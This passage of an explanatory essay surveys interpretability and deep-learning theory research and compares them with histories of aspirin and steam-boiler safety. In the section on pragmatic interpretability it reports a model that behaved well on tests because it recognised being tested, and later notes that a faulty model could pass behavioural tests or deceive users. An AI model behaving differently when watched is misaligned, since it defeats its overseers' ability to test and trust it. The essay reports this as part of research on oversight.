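In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and answered Austin. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin, although there was also a more direct path. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. The graph predicted that specific new answer, which is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step and had not just memorised a similar sentence.

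They also asked how the model writes rhymes. They expected it to improvise until the end of a line and then find a word that fit. This expectation guided their search, but they found something else. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the line ending in "rabbit", and changing those features at that point changed the ending. They found planned words like these in about half the poems they examined.

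The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and the cases they published all come from the successes. They say that even in those cases, the diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing.

### Autoencoders on practical tasks

If autoencoders find the concepts that a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by using them to detect harmful requests, including some disguised in ways that did not appear in the detector's training data.

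They compared autoencoders with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that learns from labelled examples how to weight the model's internal numbers. The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar tricks. A detector that used one autoencoder feature could not fit its training examples. A detector that used about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar tricks. Probes also did worse on the autoencoder's rebuilt version of the activity than on the original, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

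Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed the concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no such single concept. The autoencoder did help them notice accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on this kind of task with simpler methods.

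*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a more damaging test, which used artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's activity fairly well using mostly the wrong features. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues defend a narrower use, arguing that autoencoders are good at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for, even if other tools work better for known concepts.

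### The ambitious and the pragmatic

Neel Nanda, who did most of the work on the addition network, went on to lead Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In late 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Instead, it would work on specific safety problems, starting with the simplest methods and judging all methods by measurable results. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

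The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activity on a pair of prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had fixed a broken test with only a rough idea of how the model worked, and autoencoders had not worked any better.

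Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, argues for the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. A method that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning when models change, and Gao thinks real understanding is more likely to carry over. He points to progress on circuits. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. He says his group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

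These models are unusual, though. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained them from scratch with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few connections, which makes the models easier to read but less capable for their size. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* adds that cutting a network down to the parts that seem to matter can produce a neat circuit that the full network doesn't use. Earlier researchers had even got good performance by cutting down networks with random weights.

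Gao concedes that every technique currently scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation. One reader replied that a model absorbs so much detail about the world that no person could keep a full account of the model in mind, and that anyone who settles for a good approximation more or less agrees with the pragmatists. This is a fair point about whole models, but it is weaker for single behaviours, where the addition network shows what a complete account looks like.

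### Are neurons the right parts after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been wrong to give up on neurons. He had helped to start that shift himself. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, and they took it for superposition. He now thinks they misread it, because no later part of the network recovers the car from those neurons. He blames most of the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 on flaws in its design. With ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, he found at least 99 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

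Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI estimated that about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model were interpretable. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and warns that the exact figure depends on what counts as one job.

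Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), from an Anthropic fellowship programme. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron promotes the word "John" in response to both a question about the author of a Gospel and one about password-cracking software, because the software is called John the Ripper. Judged only by what activates it, this neuron would seem to mix unrelated concepts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that a single fact usually involves many neurons, though most of these represent something related to it.

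*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) measured how many neurons matter at any moment. In one model, switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the studied activations for each word raised the error rate by only 2.9 per cent.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same error, but a greater number of them. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for each word. Even if every one of those neurons has a clear job, nobody could follow what they do together without some way to simplify it.

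A compromise is also possible. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the shared channel that carries results from layer to layer, but not in the neurons. If she is right, both sides have been describing real parts of the same model. Interpretability researchers have explained several behaviours without yet agreeing on a basic unit, whereas biologists had settled on the cell as one long before they understood most of what cells do.

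### Where the concepts came from

The idea of a feature comes mostly from neuroscience. In the late 1950s neuroscientists found cells in the frog's eye and the cat's brain that respond to particular shapes or movements, and called them feature detectors. The word "circuit" came from electrical engineering, also through neuroscience, but without a precise definition. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that interpretability still needs a clearer account of what the basic computations in a network are.

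Superposition has a more mixed origin. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that a concept need not match a single neuron to Paul Smolensky's work of 1986, which used artificial networks as models of the mind. The mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter one, when most numbers in the long list are zero, owes much to work in the 2000s on reconstructing images and signals from few measurements. An ancestor of the sparse autoencoder came from brain research. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, trying to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, trained a program to rebuild photographs from a few active elements at a time. The elements it learned looked like edges.

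Some concepts did come from looking at networks, such as recursive generalisation, Cammarata's alternative to superposition. He watched neurons during training and saw that what they detect branches out from a starting point. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" never appear side by side. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detects an arbitrary mixture.

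Most of the problems and nearly all the decisive observations have come from trained networks, while many of the concepts came from elsewhere, as they did for aspirin. Taking networks apart has had modest practical benefits so far. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that adjusting neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained tools can, but that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on examples. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models answered as if they had forgotten it, but most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

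## What theories of learning have explained

Interpretability researchers mostly explain one trained network at a time, while learning theorists look for explanations that cover many networks at once. The theorists' best-known question is why a program trained on a limited number of examples does well on new ones. By the 1970s, statisticians had a good answer for simple programs.

### Classical bounds

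Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use the example of someone who wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones by colour and softness. She tastes m mangoes and considers a class of possible rules, H. Then she picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the mangoes she has tasted. A useless rule might fit those mangoes by luck, and the more rules she considers, the likelier this becomes. If the class contains |H| rules, a standard bound is

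|true error − training error| ≤ √( ln(2|H|/δ) / 2m )

The training error is the share of the m examples that a rule gets wrong, and the true error is its chance of getting a new one wrong. The bound holds for every rule in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if all the mangoes come independently from the same source. With 1,000 rules, 1,000 mangoes and δ at 0.05, the two errors differ by at most 7.3 percentage points. If the best rule misjudges 5 per cent of the mangoes she tasted, it will probably misjudge no more than about 12 per cent of new ones.

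Some classes contain infinitely many rules, such as all the straight lines that could separate good from bad mangoes on a graph. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed how to measure the capacity of such a class by the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way. For straight lines on a graph, that number is three. Capacity often grows with the number of adjustable weights, but Sterkenburg and colleagues mention a family of sine curves with one adjustable number and infinite capacity.

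According to this theory, a learner does well on new cases because its class is too limited to fit the training examples by chance. A large network's class is not limited in this way. If a network has 1.65 million weights, each stored as 32 bits, and trains on 50,000 images, the formula allows its error on new images to differ from its training error by up to 1,900 percentage points. No error can exceed 100 per cent, so this bound is true but useless. Theorists could still hope that training only reaches a small, simple part of the class.

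### Networks that learned nonsense

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that hope by training networks on meaningless labels. One of the team was Ben Recht, who a year later joined Rahimi in calling for better experiments. They took a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and ships, and gave each training image a random label. These are the results for a network with 1.65 million weights:

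| Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% | 14.25 points |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% | 90.22 points |

The network memorised every random label, but did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers used the same training settings as before, and training took only moderately longer. A different network learned 95.2 per cent of a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks could also fit labels to images of pure noise.

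Both rows of the table use the same architecture, training method and images. A bound that depends only on those things has to allow for a gap of 90 points, so it cannot explain why the gap is only 14 points with true labels. This result undercut several kinds of classical explanation. One popular measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is how well a class of models can match labels chosen by coin flip, on average. The experiment tested almost the same thing, so the networks would score close to the maximum.

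When Zhang and colleagues switched off weight decay and stopped adding randomly cropped copies of the images, accuracy on new photographs fell only from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent. Both techniques are forms of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its examples too closely. Many people had credited regularisation with making networks accurate on new examples.

None of this contradicts the classical theorems. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, they give a guarantee that holds for any source of data, and a learner can do well on photographs without such a guarantee. To explain its success, theorists need to know which of the many possible solutions training produces and why that solution suits photographs.

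### What theorists have answered since

Theorists know most about which solution training reaches when several fit the data. Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, with inputs of 1 and 2 and a correct output of 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−3, 4). Training that starts from zero always ends at (1, 2), because each step changes the second weight by twice as much as the first. These are also the smallest weights that fit, as measured by the sum of their squares, which is 5, compared with 25 for each of the other two pairs. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that training from zero finds the smallest weights that fit in linear models generally.

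This helps to explain a strange result that Mikhail Belkin and colleagues published in 2019. As a model grows, its error on new examples first falls and then rises, as classical statisticians would expect. But the error falls again as the model grows beyond the size needed to fit all its training data. A model that is only just large enough may need extreme weights to fit every example, while a larger one can fit them with less extreme weights.

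Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these explanations are incomplete. No theorem shows that a solution with small weights will usually be more accurate on new data. Theorists call small weights "simple", which makes the solution sound trustworthy, but the classical theorems were about simple classes of rules. This is a strong objection to simplicity as a general explanation.

Theorists have done better with networks whose layers are very wide and whose starting weights have a certain scale. Each weight in such a network changes so little in training that the network behaves like a linear model. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists can use the statistics of the data to predict accurately how well the network will do on new examples, without appealing to simplicity. But these "lazy" networks hardly change their internal features as they learn, and they often need far more examples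 than real networks do.

### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think a broader theory is emerging, and offer five kinds of evidence:

- Theorists can fully solve the training of some simplified networks.
- Networks often become easier to describe as their width or depth approaches infinity.
- Some overall quantities, such as the error, obey simple empirical laws.
- Theorists are learning how to separate the effects of training settings, such as the learning rate, from everything else.
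- Different networks trained on different data often behave alike.

The second point has a parallel in physics. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Simon notes that a hundred gas molecules in a box are very hard to describe, while a lungful of air obeys a short formula. He and his colleagues suspect that real networks approximate infinitely large ones. They would count it as evidence against this if finite size turned out to give networks some general benefit that couldn't be achieved any other way.

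The similarities between networks may come partly from the data. No method can learn from completely arbitrary data, so the data on which networks succeed must have some structure that helps them learn. In many languages, for example, the tenth most common word appears roughly a tenth as often as the most common one, and images and sounds have comparable regularities. Simon and colleagues therefore list a theory of natural data as an open problem.

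### The order in which a deep linear network learns

A deep linear network is a neural network without the rule that turns negative sums into zero. Its layers only multiply and add, so a single layer could compute anything the whole stack can. But Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that the stack learns differently from a single layer.

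They divided a task into independent patterns, each with a strength s. If a network is learning the properties of living things, the difference between animals and plants might be a strong pattern, because it affects many properties, while the difference between a robin and a canary would be a weak one. In the simplest case, a network with two layers of weights has one number for each pattern in each layer, a and b, and has learned the pattern when ab equals s. Training changes them at the rates

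da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

with time in suitable units. Each number grows in proportion to the other, so learning is very slow while both are small. If they start equal, their product u = ab follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This equation also describes a population that grows exponentially until it runs out of room. Suppose u starts at 0.001 for two patterns, one of strength 4 and one of strength 1. At time 1.04 the network has learned half of the strong pattern but less than 1 per cent of the weak one. It reaches half of the weak pattern at time 3.45. With a single layer the equation would be dw/dt = s − w, and the network would learn half of each pattern by time 0.69.

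Depth alone therefore makes a network learn strong patterns first, with long periods of little progress followed by sudden improvement. Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with an ordinary nonlinear network that learned 32 items arranged in a family tree. The learning curves were similar, though the researchers warned that the similarity probably depends on the task. They had also assumed uncorrelated inputs and, for the exact solution, specially arranged starting weights. But researchers have since found many nonlinear networks that learn simpler functions before more complicated ones.

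Saxe and colleagues also used the analysis to choose starting weights that let very deep linear networks learn almost as quickly as shallow ones. They found that the same method helped signals pass through deep nonlinear networks.

### Carrying a learning rate from small models to large ones

The learning rate, η in the training rule, sets the size of each step. Developers cannot afford to try dozens of values on a huge model, so they want to find the best value on a small one. With the usual settings, the value that works best on a small model often doesn't suit a large one. In one test in *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the best learning rate changed about tenfold as layers grew from 256 to 8,192 units.

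They explain the cause with a linear network that has one input, one output and n units in between. Each first-layer weight starts at a size of about 1, and each second-layer weight at about 1/√n, with random signs. For an input of 1, the output is the sum of n products. Their random signs make most of them cancel, so the total is about 1 at any width.

The first training step changes each second-layer weight in proportion to the first-layer weight feeding the same unit. When the network multiplies these changes by the first-layer weights, the products are proportional to squares, so they all have the same sign and do not cancel. If each unit adds 0.01, the output changes by 1 in a network with 100 units, which may be reasonable, but by 100 in a network with 10,000 units, and training goes badly wrong.

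Lowering the learning rate everywhere would prevent this, but it would make a wide network lazy. The solution, which its inventors call the maximal update parametrization, or µP, gives each layer its own rule. In this example, µP makes the second layer's learning rate 100 times smaller in the network with 10,000 units, so the output again changes by 1. It also shrinks that layer's starting weights and raises the first layer's learning rate, so that both layers keep learning. In general, a layer's learning rate is

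η = η₀ × widthᶜ

where theory supplies the exponent c for each kind of layer and developers find η₀ by experiment on a small model. For the hidden layers of a language model trained with Adam, a popular variant of the usual training rule, c is −1, so a layer four times as wide gets a quarter of the learning rate.

Yang and colleagues tuned the training settings on a model with 40 million weights, then used them for a model with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much computation as the training. Simon told Imbue that developers used the technique widely in the period of GPT-4 and GPT-5. He compares it to testing a scale model of a bridge, which is informative only if engineers know how strength changes with size.

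It is less clear that µP works for the reason its inventors gave. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found that µP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training in realistic cases. After that, weight decay keeps the changes inside the network stable, and developers could largely replace µP by modifying how they gradually raise the learning rate at the start. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) partly disagrees, reporting that some stable designs transfer well without weight decay and that weight decay cannot rescue unstable ones.

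Like batch normalisation, µP may therefore work for a different reason from the one first given. But even if the theory behind µP describes only the start of training, it led to a useful rule that trial and error had not produced.

### An empirical law that theorists partly explained

Sharpness measures how strongly a network's error curves around the current weights. In the simplest case the error is ½sw², where w is a single weight and s is the sharpness. Each training step multiplies w by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate. With η at 0.1 and a sharpness of 19, the multiplier is −0.9, so w swings from side to side but shrinks towards its best value, zero. With a sharpness of 21 the multiplier is −1.1, and the swings grow. The boundary is a sharpness of 2/η, which is 20 here.

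In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that in many networks the sharpness rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays close to that value. The simple calculation explains why 2/η is the boundary, but not why the swings do not ruin the network. Other theorists have since shown that in a real network the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. Their equations predict the path of the weights closely, at least when every step uses the whole training set. Developers of large models use only a small batch of examples at each step. There is also no full explanation of why the sharpness rises.

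### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are much more important commercially, and theorists understand them less well. They describe a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of one half, the loss for that word is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. A common form of the law is

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where L is the average loss, N the number of weights, and D the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. On those figures, a model with a billion weights and 20 billion tokens has a loss of about 2.58. Ten times as many of both brings the loss down to 2.13, and another factor of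 ten to 1.91.

A developer can use scaling laws to decide how large a model to train, but the exponents in those laws come from measurement, and no theory yet predicts them reliably across realistic settings.

Theorists have proposed several explanations for such a law. In one, language requires many skills, some much rarer than others. Suppose the kth most common skill comes up in proportion to 1/k², and a model has room for the n most common. The error from the skills it lacks is then roughly proportional to 1/n, which is a power law. In another explanation, the model approximates a smooth surface with small pieces, using more of them as it grows. This also gives a power law, with an exponent that depends on how many dimensions the surface has. As with the Meyer–Overton rule, several mechanisms fit the law, so it can't show which is right.

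Scaling laws also apply only while other things stay the same, including the type of network, the kind of data and usually the training method. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. He published measurements for OpenAI's models, hoping this would help companies agree on safety standards.

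Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models released since 2022, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

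Nobody would expect this acceleration from a fixed scaling law. In the example above, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.45 and the second by only 0.22, so if resources grow by the same factor each year, progress should slow down. Either OpenAI increased its resources much faster than before, or it changed something that a scaling law holds fixed, such as the training method. A graph of loss against date cannot distinguish these explanations. Someone who extrapolated the earlier trend would have been badly wrong, but the acceleration does not refute scaling laws, just as heating a gas does not refute Boyle's law, which applies at constant temperature.

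### Mathematics from outside

Singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that mathematicians can systematically untangle the points where such shapes cross or come to a sharp point. Hironaka was not thinking about machine learning, but decades later Sumio Watanabe used his result to study statistical models, including neural networks.

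Ordinary statistical theory assumes that each setting of a model's weights gives different predictions, but this isn't true of networks. If a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, the settings (a, b) = (2, 3) and (1, 6) give the same predictions. The settings that always give zero form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, and the usual formulas fail where the lines cross.

Watanabe showed that such models can be effectively simpler than their number of weights suggests. He studied Bayesian learning, which keeps every setting of the weights in play and gives more weight to those that fit the data well. With n examples, it favours the region of settings with the lowest value of roughly

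nL + λ ln n

where L is the average loss in that region and λ, the learning coefficient, measures its effective complexity. In ordinary models λ is half the number of weights. It is smaller when a larger share of the nearby settings work almost as well as the best one.

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and another has a loss of 0.05 and a λ of 50. With 1,000 examples, the first solution wins easily because it is simpler. At about 8,100 examples, the second overtakes it because its better fit outweighs its complexity. Some interpretability researchers think the sudden changes they see in networks during training are transitions of this kind.

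The mathematics is solid, but Watanabe's result describes Bayesian learning as the amount of data grows, whereas developers adjust a single set of weights over time. To apply the result to ordinary training, researchers would have to show that the two processes behave alike. Simon and colleagues regard singular learning theorists as allies who pursue the same goal with different tools.

Researchers have also borrowed from information theory. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) treat a language model as a compressor that should keep only what helps it predict the next words, much as an MP3 file leaves out sounds that people cannot hear. Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky had predicted in 2015 that a network first gathers information and later discards what it does not need. Conklin and colleagues report this pattern in OLMo2 7B, a language model with 7 billion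 weights, though smaller models did not compress much.

They also found that the models closest to ideal compression tended to do better on standard tests. This correlation does not show that compression causes good performance, and earlier researchers had found networks that did well on new data without compressing. The measurements are also approximate, because the researchers mostly had to consider single tokens rather than long passages.

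### The gap between solvable models and language models

Critics of learning mechanics point out that the networks theorists can solve are very primitive. Deep linear networks learn in interesting ways but can compute only linear functions, while lazy networks can compute more complicated functions but learn hardly any features. Theorists have solved a few models that avoid both limitations, but each covers only a small part of what real networks do. Simon and colleagues accept that the theory will take a long time to reach language models, and hope that partial theories will be useful before then.

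Simon and colleagues' best example of a useful theory is µP, and critics can fairly ask why there are so few others after decades of work. Most of the theory explains behaviour that experimenters had already noticed. They reply that deep learning's successes are recent, that many more researchers now work on the problem, and that other sciences took decades to develop. These are good reasons not to give up, but they would apply equally to a research programme that was going to fail.

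### Is learning theory outside theory?

Classical learning theory is an outside theory for modern networks, but a closely related one. Vapnik and Chervonenkis wanted to explain how machines learn from examples, and the machines of their time included simple ancestors of today's networks. Information theory came from further away, because Shannon was studying communication. Singular learning theory is only partly an outside theory. Its geometry came from pure mathematics, but Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient to describe models such as neural networks.

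Learning mechanics is mainly a theory of neural networks as a class. Researchers borrowed a great deal of mathematics to develop it, but they introduced most of its central concepts, such as lazy training and µP, to explain neural networks. Saxe and colleagues are a partial exception, since they were also interested in how children learn to distinguish kinds of things.

The decisive observations also came largely from experiments on networks. Researchers trained networks on random labels, measured their sharpness, and varied their width and learning rate. These experiments count as inspection in the broad sense of measuring a working artifact, although Zhang and colleagues learned something important without examining their networks' internals.

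## How far the historical cases carry over to AI

Researchers can copy a neural network at no cost, run the copy with one part changed, and record everything that happens inside, which nobody could do with a steam engine. If such differences matter enough, the history of engines and drugs may be a poor guide to how people will come to understand AI.

### How neural networks differ from earlier artifacts

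The people who explained aspirin could not measure most of what they wanted to know about. Vane had to detect a short-lived substance with a strip of rabbit aorta. Nothing in a neural network is hard to measure in this way. Simon and colleagues add that researchers even know the exact rule by which training changes the weights, whereas in most complex systems they would have to infer such a rule from observations. This makes networks much easier to inspect, but it also means that when researchers fail to understand one, poor instruments are seldom the reason. They are more likely to lack the right concept, as they did with the networks that multiply, so easy access also makes theory more valuable.

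Nobody designed a trained network's internal structure, which makes it more like a body than an engine. But biologists cannot rerun evolution, whereas network researchers can rerun training and watch the parts form. This difference favours an exchange between the two approaches, in which researchers find the parts by inspection and use theory to explain why training produced them. Simon and colleagues suggest that if a network's structure mostly reflects its data, people who study networks may be studying the data and whatever produced them. Some critics conclude that the field needs a theory of data instead of a theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues think it needs both, since researchers must also explain how a network learns the structure in the data.

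AI models also go out of date very quickly. Human bodies have hardly changed since 1899, so what Vane learned about aspirin in 1971 still holds. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of leading models by the research group Epoch AI, and newer models came out before the write-up was finished. A detailed map of one model's circuits could become obsolete just as fast, which is a good argument for a theory that covers the whole class of models. That argument is weaker if successive models share most of their circuits, or if researchers can automate the mapping. Researchers who inspect models can also reuse their methods on a new one, even when their old findings no longer apply.

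Experiments on networks are easy to run, and Simon and colleagues' first advice to newcomers is to do them often. They also isolate the effect of a single change unusually well. Jurd and Rudolph had to breed mutant mice and compare them with other mice to test one amino acid, but a network can be its own control, because a researcher can change one number and repeat the same input. Such experiments help both inspection and theory, and ideas should pass between the two faster than they did in the nineteenth century. However, experiments on training are easy to run only for small networks, so researchers still need a theory of how the results change with size.

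### A general theory and a particular boiler

People want to know why neural networks in general work so well and whether a particular model is safe. Steam engineers similarly wanted to know how engines work in general and whether a particular boiler was safe. Carnot answered much of the general question, but his answer was little help in judging a particular boiler.

His theory favoured hot steam at high pressure. Watt had opposed high pressure because he thought boilers would explode, and he was right. In a paper reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), the computer scientist Nancy Leveson cites an official estimate that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. She writes that engineers quickly learned a lot about how steam behaves in the cylinder but understood little about corrosion or why boilers burst.

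The strain on a cylindrical boiler is roughly

stress = pr/t

where p is the steam pressure above that of the atmosphere, r the boiler's radius and t the thickness of its plates. Suppose a boiler is 60 inches across and works at 60 pounds per square inch. If its plates are half an inch thick, the iron has to withstand 60 × 30/0.5, or 3,600 pounds per square inch. If rust has eaten them down to an eighth of an inch, the figure is 14,400. The steam is at about 153 °C in either case, so with a condenser at 40 °C Carnot's limit on efficiency is about 27 per cent for both boilers. His formula doesn't contain the thickness of the plates.

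### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for promoting the mechanical arts, began to investigate explosions. The US Treasury paid for the experiments. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, this was the first time the federal government had funded private research.

Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008) lists several popular theories of why boilers exploded, including hydrogen gas, electricity, and cold water that flashed into steam when it touched overheated metal. Alexander Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, led the experiments. He and his colleagues built a small glass boiler with brass ends, which let them watch the water, and an iron one three feet long. When they added water to an overheated boiler, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more. They also blew up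 boilers in a quarry. A slow rise in pressure turned out to be just as deadly as a sudden one, although steamboat men believed that only a sudden rise could cause an explosion. A second group measured how heat affects the strength of iron and copper.

This was inspection, mostly of boilers built for the purpose, and it ruled out several bad theories. Bache also tried to use the theory of heat to prevent explosions, with less success. According to Bernhardt, Bache thought of the steam engine as a practical version of an ideal heat engine, and concluded that the root cause of explosions was heat and not pressure. He therefore wanted an alarm containing an alloy that would melt at a chosen temperature. The inventor Cadwallader Evans perfected such an alarm in 1850, and by 1855 the Treasury had installed it on hundreds of steamboats. The boats' engineers called it "humbug", and by the early 1860s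 they had got rid of it. It apparently didn't work well, but the engineers also resented losing control of their machinery, so the theory was not the only reason it failed.

### What inspectors could find

In 1838 the U.S. Congress provided for boiler inspectors who had no financial interest in making steam engines, but they had almost no power to stop an unsafe boat. According to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, boiler explosions on steamboats killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed a stronger law, which set boiler standards and required licences for those who operated passenger boats.

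Explosions fell sharply at first, but Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1995), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, point out that steamboats were already becoming safer per passenger mile. They think the government's research may have done more good than its rules. If so, general knowledge about boilers saved many lives, even though the general theory of engines contributed little to it.

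In Britain, Edward Marten collected records of 1,046 steam boiler explosions. In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), he could assign a cause to 649 of them, and the largest group, 145, came from boilers that were corroded or worn out. One common safety test was to fill a boiler with water at well above its working pressure and see whether it held. Marten warned that old boilers known to be dangerously corroded had passed this test at twice their working pressure. Alarms for low water or high pressure didn't help with corrosion either. He thought the surest check was to examine every part often, inside and out, and he wanted owners to choose boilers that a person could get into.

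Marten was not a neutral source, since he was chief engineer of a boiler inspection company, but later figures support him. According to Leveson, boiler explosions in 1905 killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, which had only about twice the population. She credits Britain's earlier enforcement of high standards for design, operation and inspection.

An AI model with a hidden fault can pass a test of its outward behaviour, much as a faulty boiler can pass a water-pressure test. The model might also recognise that it is being tested, which a boiler can't do. Nobody can use a scaling law to find out whether a particular model deceives its users, just as nobody can use Carnot's formula to find out whether a particular boiler has rusted. These limits support Amodei's case for looking inside each model.

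But Marten knew what to look for. He had a thousand explosions to learn from, and an engineer could measure a plate and work out what pressure it would bear. Nobody yet knows which of a network's numbers would reveal a fault the way a thin plate did in a boiler. The boiler inspectors also relied on a general theory relating stress to thickness. AI inspectors need a theory too, and it may be quite different from the one that explains why large networks make fewer errors. A good definition of a feature would probably help them more than a derivation of the scaling laws.

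### How long explanations take

Aspirin's users waited at least 74 years for an explanation, and engine builders waited well over a century. Neural networks began winning major image-recognition contests by wide margins in 2012, so a wait as long as aspirin's would last until at least 2086. AI developers don't expect to have that long. Amodei hoped in 2025 for a reliable scan within five to ten years, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

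These long delays are a poor basis for a forecast, though, because most of the time was spent waiting for other sciences. Aspirin's explanation came only six years after the biochemistry it depended on. Explanations of small networks have come faster still. OpenAI researchers reported grokking in 2022, and by the end of 2023 others had taken apart a network that did it and mathematically derived the waves it used. If the concepts needed to explain large models already exist, more researchers and computers could shorten the wait considerably. Otherwise, it's hard to say how long it will take.

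People may also be slow to act on an explanation. The Franklin Institute's members recommended inspections and minimum standards in the 1830s, but Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852.

### AI systems as researchers

AI systems may help to explain how they work, whereas steam engines could not help with the mathematics of heat. Some people go further and say that AI will understand itself before humans do, so human researchers have little reason to work on a theory.

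Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, so the work can help in the near term. They also doubt that an AI working alone will suddenly solve deep learning theory, and expect the breakthroughs to come from scientists who work with AI. Finally, anyone who wants people to oversee AI systems needs a theory that people can understand, unless they trust the systems to oversee themselves.

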